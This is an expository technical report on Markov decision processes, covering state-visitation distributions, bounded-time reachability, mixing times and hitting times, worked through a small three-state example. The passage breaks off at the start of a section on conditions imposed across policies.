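# Mixing and reachability in Markov decision processes: when sampled trajectories suffice to estimate state visits

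## Decision processes, policies and the state-visitation distribution

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the current state is $s$ and the decision maker takes action $a$. Earlier states and actions do not affect that probability. Most treatments add a reward for each state and action, and a rule for drawing the first state. The MDP is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the results of its own actions. Operations researchers also use it to model inventories and queues.

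A learner in such a process usually does not know $p$. It observes trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and can count its visits to each state to estimate how often its policy leads there in general. The accuracy of this estimate depends especially on whether the learner can reach every state and how soon the starting state stops affecting which states it visits.

A policy is a rule giving the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state; it is stationary if it does not change over time. Under a stationary policy the actions average out, and what remains is a Markov chain over states alone, the induced chain, with transition matrix

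$$P_\pi(s, s') = \sum_a p(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

An MDP induces one Markov chain for each stationary policy, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*. Reachability and mixing are primarily properties of a chain, so a learner that changes its policy may gain or lose them.

### A process with three states

A small process is enough to show most of what can happen. It has states 1, 2 and 3 and two actions.

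| From state | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
| 2 | to 3 | to 1 |
| 3 | to 1 or stay in 3, probability 1/2 each | to 2 or stay in 3, probability 1/2 each |

Two policies recur in what follows. The random policy picks a or b with equal probability everywhere, and its induced chain is

$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

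The cycling policy takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, so the process alternates between those two states forever. The policy's choice in state 3 hardly matters, because either action leaves state 3 with probability 1/2 at each step, and the process never returns.

### Why the visits matter

The plainest reason to care is that visits determine value. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove the well-known identity

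$$J_\pi = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a)$$

for a policy's reward per step, both in the long run and with discounting. Since $d_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, a learner that knows its own policy needs only the shares of the states. Suppose the three-state process pays 1 for every step in state 3 and nothing elsewhere. In the long run the random policy earns 1/2 per step and the cycling policy earns nothing.

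Some goals involve state visits but no reward. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) ask what an agent should learn before it has a task. They propose a policy whose visits spread over the states as evenly as possible, as measured by the entropy $-\sum_s d_\pi(s) \log d_\pi(s)$. In the three-state process, an agent can spend one third of its time in each state if it takes a in states 1 and 3 and tosses a fair coin in state 2. None of the eight deterministic stationary policies achieves this even spread. For any fixed reward some deterministic policy is optimal, so no fixed reward can have the even spread as its only optimum here, which is an instance of a general result of Zahavy and colleagues. The method therefore changes the reward as it runs. It estimates the current visits $\hat d$, sets the reward for being in state $s$ to $-\log \hat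 d(s) - 1$, finds a good policy for that reward, adds it to a mixture and repeats. A rarely visited state gets a high reward, and a small error in its estimated share can change that reward a lot. This is one reason to smooth the logarithm, as the method does, by adding a small constant inside it.

Counting state visits in sampled trajectories also takes a lot of computation. For this reason, Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, compute a maximum-entropy policy using iterative updates that need no separate estimate of visits. They test the method in deterministic grid worlds.

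Imitation learning also depends on state visits. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that a standard way of learning from an expert amounts to matching the expert's visits to state-action pairs. But the learner has only a finite set of the expert's trajectories, and in a large environment most pairs never occur in them. Exact matching would bar the learner from those pairs merely because they are missing from the data, so Ho and Ermon penalise differences smoothly instead. Safety and resource limits also involve visits, as caps of the form $\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a) \le C$, where $c$ is a cost. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) notes that exploration methods that ignore such caps cannot guarantee they will be met. A learner that underestimates its time in a costly state can exceed a cap even when its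 estimated cost is within it.

### Three ways to count visits

"How often" has at least three meanings. The simplest refers to a single moment: $d_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$. With distributions written as rows, $d_t = d_0 P_\pi^t$. The discounted distribution weights early moments more heavily,

$$d_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t d_t(s), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

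and is the distribution of the state at which the process halts if, at every moment, it halts with probability $1-\gamma$. (Some authors, Ho and Ermon among them, leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, and their entries then sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.) The long-run average treats all moments alike:

$$d_{\text{avg}}(s) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} d_t(s).$$

Started in state 1, the two policies give the following shares for states 1, 2 and 3.

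| Distribution | Random policy | Cycling policy |
|---|---|---|
| At time 1 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1, 0) |
| At time 2 | (3/8, 1/8, 1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | (0.575, 0.175, 0.250) | (0.667, 0.333, 0) |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | (0.309, 0.241, 0.450) | (0.526, 0.474, 0) |
| Long-run average | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

Discounting gives more weight to states visited early, though this effect shrinks as γ approaches 1. The effect is small in an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026), in which a machine is either good or worn and the policy replaces it once worn. If the machine starts out good and γ = 0.9, the discounted share of the good state is 0.6897, compared with 0.6667 in the long run. The effect is larger when the cycling policy starts in state 3. At γ = 0.9, that state receives 18% of the discounted weight, although its long-run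 share is zero.

For a stationary policy on finitely many states, the long-run average of $d_t$ always exists, but $d_t$ itself may not converge. It does not converge under the cycling policy, because the process is in state 1 at even times and in state 2 at odd times. Definitions of the average-reward visitation distribution vary in the literature. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) defines it as the limit of $d_t$, which leaves the cycling policy without one, so the long-run average is the safer definition.

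If a learner keeps changing its policy, the fraction of time it has spent in each state may never converge. For example, if it alternates between the random and the cycling policy in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, its share of time in state 3 keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 1/3. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles such policies by using the whole set of values that the running averages keep returning to.

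### Stationary distributions, and states that drop out

A distribution $\mu$ over states is stationary for the induced chain if one step leaves it unchanged, $\mu P_\pi = \mu$. Under the random policy, every row of the matrix has 1/2 in its last column, so $\mu(3) = 1/2$. Solving $\mu(1) = \mu(2)/2 + 1/8$ and $\mu(2) = \mu(1)/2 + 1/8$ then gives $\mu(1) = \mu(2) = 1/4$. Under the cycling policy, state 3 keeps half its weight at each step and receives none from the other states, so $\mu(3) = \mu(3)/2$, which gives $\mu(3) = 0$. States 1 and 2 must have equal weight, so $\mu = (1/2, 1/2, 0)$. In both cases $\mu$ is the long-run average from the table. A state with positive weight has an average return time of $1/\mu(s)$, so the random policy returns to state 1 every four steps on average and to state 3 every two.

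A state is transient under a policy if the process, starting there, returns with probability less than 1, and recurrent if that probability is 1. A transient state gets finitely many visits and has weight zero in every stationary distribution. State 3 is transient under the cycling policy, and a process that starts there visits it twice on average. Whether a state is transient depends on the policy. Under the random policy, the process spends more time in state 3 than in any other state.

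Recurrent states fall into classes that the process cannot leave and within which it can go from any state to any other. A chain with one recurrent class has exactly one stationary distribution, and its long-run average does not depend on the start. With two classes, each has its own stationary distribution, and which one a trajectory ends up following depends on the start or on chance. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* cites this as the reason a stationary distribution need not be the limit of $d_t$. As the cycling policy shows, $d_t$ can also fail to converge with a single class if the process moves through it with a fixed period. For the MDP as a whole, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) states that the long-run average is independent of the start when the MDP is unichain, meaning that every stationary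 deterministic policy has a single recurrent class.

To say how far one distribution is from another, the usual measure is total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(d, d') = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_s |d(s) - d'(s)|,$$

which runs from 0 for equal distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any one set of states. It also has a direct meaning for value: if rewards depend on the state and lie between 0 and 1, two distributions at distance ε imply average rewards that differ by at most ε. Under the random policy started in state 1, the distance from $d_t$ to $\mu$ is 3/4 at time 0, then 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, halving at every step. Started in state 3, it is zero after one step. Mixing time, in essence, measures how long the worst start takes. Under the cycling policy started in state 1 the distance stays at 1/2 for ever.

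### Two errors in one frequency

Suppose now that a learner follows one trajectory for $n$ steps and records $\hat d_n(s)$, the fraction of them spent in state $s$. Write $\bar d_n$ for the expected value of this fraction, which is the average of $d_0, \dots, d_{n-1}$. The error against the long-run share splits in two:

$$\hat d_n(s) - \mu(s) = \underbrace{\hat d_n(s) - \bar d_n(s)}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{\bar d_n(s) - \mu(s)}_{\text{dependence on the start}}.$$

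Sampling noise varies between runs and averages to zero, while the error due to the starting state is the same in every run from that state. Under the random policy, every state leads to state 3 with probability 1/2 at the next step, so visits to state 3 after the start behave like tosses of a fair coin. Over 100 steps from state 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the start contributes an error of −0.005. With more steps, the noise shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the effect of the start like $1/n$. In a chain that stays in one region for a long time before moving to another, successive visits add little new information, and both errors take many more steps to become small.

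How a learner can reduce either error depends on whether it can restart. Simulators and games allow restarts, and Hazan and colleagues assume them. Their estimator runs $m$ separate trajectories, computes the fraction of them in each state at each time $t$, and combines these fractions with weights proportional to $\gamma^t$. The trajectories are independent, which makes the noise easy to control. The start adds no error because the discounted distribution is defined over trajectories from that start. The only distortion comes from cutting the trajectories short, and it is small. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the steps after the first 44 carry less than 1% of the weight.

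If the target is the long-run share, only longer runs reduce the estimate's dependence on the starting state, however many restarts are used. A million runs of the random policy from state 1, each observed at time 1, give a very precise estimate of (0, 1/2, 1/2), which is at distance 1/4 from the stationary distribution. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore continue each run until the chain has mixed and treat its last state as one draw from the stationary distribution, so each draw requires a whole run. They also assume that mixing is complete after finitely many steps, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. Under the random policy from state 1, the distance to the stationary distribution halves at every step but never reaches zero.

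Many real processes can't be restarted, so the learner has one long trajectory whose successive states depend on each other. The effect of the starting state fades if the process has a single recurrent class, but may persist if it has more than one. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, describe a process whose first action leads to one of two states that the agent can never leave. If the policy picks the first of these with probability $p$, the expected long-run shares of time spent in the two states are $p$ and $1-p$. A single trajectory gives long-run shares of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, however long it runs, and the learner can observe the other state only in further trajectories.

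In their experiments, Santos and colleagues then gave every state a small probability of jumping to any other, which merged the two classes into one. The gap between one trajectory and the expectation disappeared for goals that depend on long-run shares, but it remained for goals that depend on discounted shares, even with infinitely long trajectories. This is because discounting puts nearly all the weight on the first few multiples of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which a single trajectory contains only once.

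## Reaching every state within a bounded time, and the mixing time that follows

A chain with a single recurrent class may forget its starting state in three steps or in three million. To bound the error that the start leaves in an estimate, a learner needs a condition with numbers in it. Bounded-time reachability is a simple one. Fix a policy, and let $P$ be the transition matrix of its induced chain on $S$ states. The condition holds with constants $(T, \delta)$, where $\delta > 0$, if

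$$P^T(i,j) \ge \delta \quad \text{for all states } i \text{ and } j.$$

Wherever the process starts, its chance of being in any given state exactly $T$ steps later is then at least δ.

Each row of $P^T$ sums to 1, so δ is at most $1/S$. A process that starts from the stationary distribution μ still has distribution μ after $T$ steps, so $\mu(j) \ge \delta$ for every state $j$ and no state is transient. If the condition holds at $T$, it also holds at $T+1$ with the same δ, because the first step leads to some state and the remaining $T$ steps go from there to any given state with probability at least δ.

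For the random policy in the three-state process, two steps are enough:

$$P^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3/8 & 1/8 & 1/2 \\ 1/8 & 3/8 & 1/2 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest entry is 1/8, so the condition holds with $T = 2$ and $\delta = 1/8$. It fails at $T = 1$ because state 1 cannot transition directly to itself.

Now consider the policy "always a". It moves from state 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and from 3 it returns to 1 or stays, with probability 1/2 each. Its third and fourth powers are

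$$P^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/4 & 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/8 & 1/4 & 5/8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^4 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/8 & 1/4 & 5/8 \\ 5/16 & 1/8 & 9/16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from state 1, the process cannot be in state 2 after three steps. After four steps it can be in any state, each with probability at least 1/8, so $T = 4$ and $\delta = 1/8$. Both policies have the stationary distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), so the long-run share of time spent in each state is not enough to distinguish them.

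### Weaker conditions

A chain is irreducible if the process can eventually get from every state to every other. Irreducibility does not guarantee bounded-time reachability. For example, a two-state chain that switches states at every step, as the process does between states 1 and 2 under the cycling policy, is irreducible, but every power of its matrix contains zeros. The zeros remain because the chain has period 2, meaning that it can return to a state only after an even number of steps. A chain is aperiodic if its possible return times to a state have no common divisor above 1.

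Aperiodicity alone is not enough either. In the three-state process, let the policy take b in state 1 and a in states 2 and 3. States 1 and 2 both lead to 3, and state 3 leads to 1 or back to itself. A process that starts in state 2 leaves it and never returns. States 1 and 3 form the only recurrent class, which is aperiodic because state 3 can follow itself, and the stationary distribution is (1/3, 0, 2/3). From any start, the total variation distance to this distribution is at most 1/3 after one step and at most 1/6 after two.

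The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the number of steps after which this distance is at most 1/4 from any starting state. Here it is 2, so the chain mixes quickly although it never reaches state 2 again. Dewanto and Gallagher allow such chains because they do not require every state to recur. Being unable to return to state 2 does no harm if the learner needs only long-run shares, since the correct share for state 2 is zero, but it matters if the learner needs to find out what happens in that state.

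Another weaker property involves a state's hitting time, which is the number of steps until the process first visits it. In a finite irreducible chain every expected hitting time is finite. Let $h$ be the largest of them. By Markov's inequality, the process fails to visit a given state within $2h$ steps (rounded up to a whole number) with probability at most 1/2, wherever it starts. If it fails, the same bound applies to the next $2h$ steps, and so on, so the probability of missing the state for $2hk$ steps is at most $2^{-k}$. *Missing Mass Concentration for Markov Chains* (2020) relies on a bound of this kind. But the bound is about visiting a state by a certain time, whereas bounded-time reachability is about being in the state at that time. The flipping chain has visited both states after one step, yet it fails the condition at every $T$.

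Periods are not just a textbook curiosity. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, describes a warehouse whose demand follows a cycle of $m$ seasons. The stock level alone does not make a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities, because the same stock means different things in summer and in winter. The season therefore has to be part of the state, which pairs the current stock with the current season, and the season moves on by one at each step. Suppose that this chain is irreducible under the warehouse's ordering policy. Every return to a state takes a multiple of $m$ steps. The stationary distribution gives each season weight $1/m$, but someone who knows the starting season knows the season at every later time. The states of that season thus have probability 1 at time $t$ and stationary weight $1/m$, so

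$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P^t(s,\cdot), \mu\big) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

With four seasons the distance never falls below 3/4. The mixing time is infinite, while the expected hitting times are all finite.

An analyst can still estimate how often the warehouse runs out of stock because, as under the cycling policy, the long-run average exists even though the distribution at a given time never converges. The analyst could also observe the warehouse once per cycle. If the period is exactly $m$, the chain observed every $m$ steps is irreducible and aperiodic on the states of one season and, as shown below, satisfies bounded-time reachability there.

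### Some policy can get there

All the conditions so far concern one fixed policy. A much weaker claim about an MDP is that for each pair of states there is some policy that leads from the first to the second. Such an MDP is called communicating. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how easy the travel is by the diameter,

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \, \min_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps to first reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\big],$$

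which is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. The minimum sits inside the maximum, so each pair of states may use a policy of its own.

In the three-state process the diameter is 2. From states 1 and 2, the learner can reach either other state in one step by choosing the right action. From state 3, action a leads to state 1 with probability 1/2 at each step, and action b leads to state 2 with the same probability, so either trip takes two steps on average. The small diameter means that a learner could reach every state quickly, but the cycling policy never returns to state 3, so a record of visits under that policy contains no returns to it.

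The diameter is the natural quantity for a learner that can choose its own actions. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner give an algorithm whose total reward over $n$ steps falls short of the best policy's by order $D S \sqrt{A n}$, up to logarithms, where $D$ is the diameter, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) requires only a weakly communicating MDP for one of its algorithms, which also allows states that are transient under every stationary policy. Neither a finite diameter nor weak communication determines how a given policy spreads its visits, and a requirement that covers many policies at once is separate and stronger.

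### Irreducible and aperiodic together

Neither irreducibility nor aperiodicity is enough alone, but a finite chain that has both always satisfies bounded-time reachability for some $T$. If a process can return to a state in 3 steps and in 5, it can also return in 8, so the sum of two possible return times is itself a possible return time. Aperiodicity means that these times have no common divisor above 1, and a set of positive whole numbers with that property that is closed under addition contains every sufficiently large number. The process can therefore be back at its starting state at any given step after some point. Because the chain is irreducible, there is a path from that state to every other state, and since there are finitely many states, one $T$ works for all pairs.

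Helmut Wielandt found in 1950 how large this $T$ can be. Mathematicians call a nonnegative matrix primitive if some power of it has only positive entries, and they call the smallest such power its exponent. Wielandt's theorem, which *A Note on the Exponents of Primitive Companion Matrices* (2019) recounts, bounds the exponent of a primitive $S \times S$ matrix by

$$(S-1)^2 + 1 .$$

*G+ Method in Action* (2023) states the theorem as a test for primitivity: a matrix is primitive if and only if raising it to the power $S^2 - 2S + 2$, the same number as above, makes every entry positive. For three states, checking $P^5$ is enough, because if it has a zero entry, so does every other power.

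No smaller bound would do for all chains. The extreme case is the Wielandt graph, which *A bound on the scrambling index of a primitive matrix using Boolean rank* (2009) describes as a cycle $1 \to 2 \to \dots \to S \to 1$ with one extra arrow from $S-1$ to 1. It has a long loop of $S$ steps and a short loop of $S-1$. The short loop misses state $S$, so a return to that state must use the long loop at least once and takes

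$$S + aS + b(S-1)$$

steps for some whole numbers $a, b \ge 0$. The largest number that is not of the form $aS + b(S-1)$ is $S^2 - 3S + 1$. Adding the compulsory $S$ shows that the process cannot be back in state $S$ after exactly $(S-1)^2$ steps. The condition fails at that time, and because it persists once it holds, it must have failed at every earlier time too.

For the three-state process, $T = 4$ always suffices, so the full five steps are never needed. State 3 can follow itself under either action. In an irreducible chain, the process can get from any state to state 3 in at most two steps, and from state 3 to any state in at most two more. It can spend any spare steps in state 3, so it can get from any state to any state in exactly four steps. "Always a" needs all four. The same argument gives $T \le 2(S-1)$ for any irreducible chain with at least one state that can follow itself.

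The exponent depends only on which transitions are possible, but δ depends on their probabilities. If every possible transition has probability at least $p_0$, then a single path of $T$ steps has probability at least $p_0^T$, so $\delta \ge p_0^T$. For "always a" this gives 1/16, half the true value. With ten states, Wielandt's bound allows $T = 82$, and for $p_0 = 1/2$ the lower bound on δ is about $2 \times 10^{-25}$. The theorem can therefore show that the condition holds, but it usually gives poor constants for an error bound.

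### Why the start fades

Under bounded-time reachability, the influence of the chain's starting state decays geometrically. The proof splits $P^T$ into a part that is the same for every starting state and a remainder.

Let $U$ be the matrix whose entries all equal $1/S$. Each of its rows is the uniform distribution. Since every entry of $P^T$ is at least δ, subtracting δ from all of them leaves nothing negative, and what remains in each row adds up to $1 - S\delta$. If $S\delta < 1$, define

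$$R(i,j) = \frac{P^T(i,j) - \delta}{1 - S\delta}.$$

The rows of $R$ are probability distributions, and

$$P^T = S\delta \, U + (1 - S\delta)\, R. \tag{1}$$

(If $S\delta = 1$, then $P^T = U$ and the process has forgotten its start completely after $T$ steps.)

Now take two starting distributions ν and λ. Multiplying either of them by $U$ gives the uniform distribution, so the first term of (1) cancels in their difference:

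$$\nu P^T - \lambda P^T = (1 - S\delta)\,(\nu - \lambda) R .$$

Applying a transition matrix never increases total variation distance, because for any vector $x$

$$\sum_j \Big| \sum_i x_i R(i,j) \Big| \le \sum_i |x_i| \sum_j R(i,j) = \sum_i |x_i| .$$

Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(\nu P^T, \lambda P^T) \le (1 - S\delta)\, \mathrm{TV}(\nu, \lambda).$$

Every block of $T$ steps shrinks the distance between any two starts by a factor of at most $1 - S\delta$. Choose $\lambda = \mu$, which does not move, and let the process start in any state $s$. The initial distance is at most 1, so after $t$ steps

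$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P^t(s,\cdot), \mu\big) \le (1 - S\delta)^{\lfloor t/T \rfloor}. \tag{2}$$

This is called a minorization argument, because $S\delta\,U$ is a lower bound on every row, and it goes back to Wolfgang Doeblin. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning for Uniformly Ergodic Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, use the general form $P^m = p\,\psi + (1-p)R$, where ψ can be any distribution that is the same for every starting state. They also use it to simulate the chain. At the start of each block of $m$ steps, they toss a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If it lands heads, they draw the state at the end of the block from ψ; otherwise, they draw it from the row of $R$ for the current state. They then draw the states in between, conditional on the two ends. The simulated process has the same law as the original, and at the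 end of the first block with heads, its state no longer depends on where it started. With $m = T$ and $p = S\delta$, that block ends after $T/(S\delta)$ steps on average.

The mixing time follows from (2). The right-hand side is at most 1/4 once the number of completed blocks reaches $\ln 4 / (-\ln(1 - S\delta))$, and since $-\ln(1-x) \ge x$,

$$t_{\text{mix}} \le T \left\lceil \frac{\ln 4}{-\ln(1 - S\delta)} \right\rceil \le T \left\lceil \frac{\ln 4}{S\delta} \right\rceil .$$

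For the random policy $S\delta = 3/8$, so each block multiplies the distance by at most 5/8. Three blocks are enough, since $(5/8)^3 \approx 0.244$, so the mixing time is at most 6 steps. The true mixing time is 1. For "always a" the factor is the same but each block has four steps, so the bound is 12 steps, and the true mixing time is 3.

### A better common part

Some of this slack comes from the choice of a uniform common part, which suits chains that spend similar time in all states. A second example from Peng shows how bad it can get. The chain has a common state and a rare one. At every step, with probability α, the process draws a fresh state, which is the rare one with probability $p$, and otherwise it stays put. Its stationary distribution is therefore $\mu = (1-p,\; p)$. For $\alpha = 1/2$ and $p = 0.001$ the transition matrix is

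$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9995 & 0.0005 \\ 0.4995 & 0.5005 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest entry is 0.0005, so the condition holds with $T = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0005$. Then $S\delta = 0.001$, and the bound on the mixing time is 1,386 steps, while the true mixing time is 2 steps.

Using a common part proportional to μ removes the discrepancy. *Lecture-15*, course notes from the Indian Institute of Science, proves convergence by subtracting from $P^T$ a multiple $c$ of the matrix whose rows all equal μ, where $c$ can be as large as the smallest ratio $P^T(i,j)/\mu(j)$. The rest of the proof is unchanged, with $1-c$ in place of $1 - S\delta$. In the chain with the rare state, $c = 1/2$, so the bound gives two steps, which is the exact number needed.

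The largest possible common part consists of the smallest entry in each column. Its weight is

$$\sum_j \min_i P^T(i,j),$$

which is never less than $S\delta$ or $c$. For the random policy at $T = 2$ the column minima are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2, with total 3/4. The distance therefore falls by a factor of at least 4 every two steps. That matches the halving at every step found earlier for a start in state 1.

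Column minima also explain why the one-way door chain mixes quickly but fails bounded-time reachability. Its one-step matrix has column minima 0, 0 and 1/2, so all rows have half their probability in common, all of it on state 3. Mixing only requires the rows to overlap on some state, but bounded-time reachability requires them to overlap on every state.

### From mixing back to reachability

A chain that has mixed to within 1/4 need not have a positive chance of being in each state. For example, "Always a" has a mixing time of 3, yet $P^3(1,2) = 0$. This is possible because state 2 has a stationary share of 1/4, which an error of 1/4 can reduce to zero. A learner who knows only $t_{\text{mix}}$ must therefore wait until the error is smaller than the smallest share, $\mu_{\min}$. Suppose $t_{\text{mix}}$ is finite and $\mu_{\min} > 0$, so that no state is transient.

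It helps to compare starts with each other as well as with μ. Write

$$\Delta(t) = \max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(P^t(s,\cdot), \mu\big), \qquad \bar\Delta(t) = \max_{s,s'} \mathrm{TV}\big(P^t(s,\cdot), P^t(s',\cdot)\big).$$

Since μ is itself an average over starts, $\Delta(t) \le \bar\Delta(t)$, and the triangle inequality gives $\bar\Delta(t) \le 2\Delta(t)$.

The useful property of $\bar\Delta$ is that it multiplies over time. Suppose two distributions are at distance $a$. They share a mass of $1-a$, which evolves identically in both, and each has an excess of mass $a$ where the other has less. After $t$ more steps the two excesses, scaled up to full distributions, are at distance at most $\bar\Delta(t)$. The whole distance is then at most $a\,\bar\Delta(t)$, and applying this to two rows of $P^s$ gives

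$$\bar\Delta(s+t) \le \bar\Delta(s)\, \bar\Delta(t).$$

By definition $\Delta(t_{\text{mix}}) \le 1/4$, so $\bar\Delta(t_{\text{mix}}) \le 1/2$, and after $q$ mixing times

$$\Delta(q\, t_{\text{mix}}) \le \bar\Delta(q\, t_{\text{mix}}) \le 2^{-q}.$$

This is why the threshold of 1/4 in the definition is convenient: once the chain has reached it, the error bound halves with every further mixing time. To bring it down to $\mu_{\min}/2$, take

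$$\tau = t_{\text{mix}} \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{2}{\mu_{\min}} \right\rceil .$$

The probability of any single state differs from its stationary value by no more than the total variation distance, so for all $i$ and $j$

$$P^\tau(i,j) \ge \mu(j) - \frac{\mu_{\min}}{2} \ge \frac{\mu(j)}{2}. \tag{3}$$

The chain thus satisfies bounded-time reachability with $T = \tau$ and $\delta = \mu_{\min}/2$. Peng proves (3) in this way without assuming that the chain is reversible (that it looks the same run forwards and backwards). The condition needs fewer than τ steps in both examples, 2 instead of 3 for the random policy and 4 instead of 9 for "always a".

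The logarithm appears because the bound covers even the rarest states. Wang and colleagues prove a converse without the logarithm, but its conclusion is weaker. After $2t_{\text{mix}}$ steps, all rows have a common part of weight at least 3/32, on a set of states whose stationary weight is at least 1/2. The smallest achievable ratio $m/p$ in a minorization is therefore at most 22 times the mixing time. They also show that the mixing time is at most $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ times any such ratio. The mixing time and the smallest ratio are thus equal up to constant factors that do not depend on the number of states. But the common part may leave out half of the chain by stationary weight, including every state that the process seldom visits, and a learner is most likely to miss those states.

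### How long until the first visit

Bounded-time reachability limits expected hitting times. If we observe the process every $T$ steps, it is in state $i$ at each observation with probability at least $\delta$, regardless of the earlier observations. The expected number of observations until it is in $i$ is therefore at most $1/\delta$. Since the process may reach $i$ sooner, between observations, every expected hitting time is at most $T/\delta$.

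Starting from the mixing time, use (3) and look every τ steps. Each look finds state $i$ with probability at least $\mu(i)/2$, so the expected hitting time of $i$ is at most $2\tau/\mu(i)$. For the largest expected hitting time $h$ this gives

$$h \le \frac{2\tau}{\mu_{\min}} = \frac{2\, t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}} \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{2}{\mu_{\min}} \right\rceil ,$$

which is of order $t_{\text{mix}}/\mu_{\min}$ up to a logarithm. (Peng needs the bound for the chain run backwards in time and proves it there by the same argument.)

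The average return time to state $i$ is $1/\mu(i)$. A return takes one step from $i$ and then at most $h$ more on average, which gives the lower bound $h \ge 1/\mu_{\min} - 1$. So any irreducible chain with a rare state has at least one starting state from which the rare state takes long to reach on average.

| Chain | Bounded-time reachability | Mixing time | Largest expected hitting time |
|---|---|---|---|
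| Random policy | T = 2, δ = 1/8 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Always a | T = 4, δ = 1/8 | 3 | 3 |
| One-way door | fails | 2 | infinite |
| Two states, always flips | fails | infinite | 1 |
| Two states, flips with probability 0.99 | T = 1, δ = 0.01 | 35 | 1.01 |
| Common and rare state, α = 1/2, p = 0.001 | T = 1, δ = 0.0005 | 2 | 2,000 |

Even in the three-state process, the policy "always a" takes longer to mix than the other policy but has a slightly shorter worst expected hitting time, because it follows a nearly fixed route with little delay.

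The disagreement is much larger in the last two rows. The chain that flips with probability 0.99 is another of Peng's examples. If such a chain stays put with probability ξ, its distance from the stationary distribution (1/2, 1/2) after $t$ steps is $\frac12 (1-2\xi)^t$. As ξ goes to zero, the mixing time grows without limit, while the expected hitting time $1/(1-\xi)$ approaches 1. An error bound based on mixing time would therefore be large for this chain, although one trajectory reaches both states almost immediately and visits them almost equally often.

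In the example with the rare state, the mixing time understates how long it takes to reach every state. After two steps the distribution is within 1/4 of stationary from either start, but the process takes 2,000 steps on average to get from the common state to the rare one. A learner that starts in the common state and observes 1,000 steps will never see the rare state with probability $(1 - 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.61$. Here $t_{\text{mix}}/\mu_{\min}$ is also 2,000, so the upper bound has the right order and the factor $1/\mu_{\min}$ cannot be removed in general. With its constant and logarithm included, the bound is 44,000.

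Definitions differ across papers, which affects comparisons of their results. Wei and colleagues use "hitting time" for the largest value of $1/\mu(s)$ over all states and policies, which is the longest average return time. In the chain with the rare state, this is 1,000, half the expected time to a first visit. They also measure mixing by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so their threshold of 1/4 corresponds to 1/8 in this report.

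Mixing and hitting times do agree once near-periodic behaviour and small sets are excluded. *Mixing times are hitting times of large sets* (2011) shows that, for irreducible reversible chains, the mixing time of the lazy version equals, up to constant factors, the longest expected time to hit a set of large stationary weight. The lazy version stays put with probability 1/2 at every step and otherwise moves as before. *Mixing and hitting times for finite Markov chains* (Oliveira, 2011) proves a counterpart in continuous time, where chains cannot be periodic. Both of Peng's chains fit this pattern. Making the nearly flipping chain lazy cuts its mixing time from 35 steps to 1. In the other chain, the rare state is too small to count as a large set, and the expected time to hit the common state is 2.002 steps, close to the mixing time of 2.

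## Asking it of all policies, of exploring policies, or of one policy

A learner usually changes its policy as it learns, so a condition on the chain induced by one policy covers only part of its data. Researchers therefore often assume reachability or mixing for a whole set of policies. Some of these assumptions are so strong that even the three-state process violates them.

That process has eight deterministic stationary policies.

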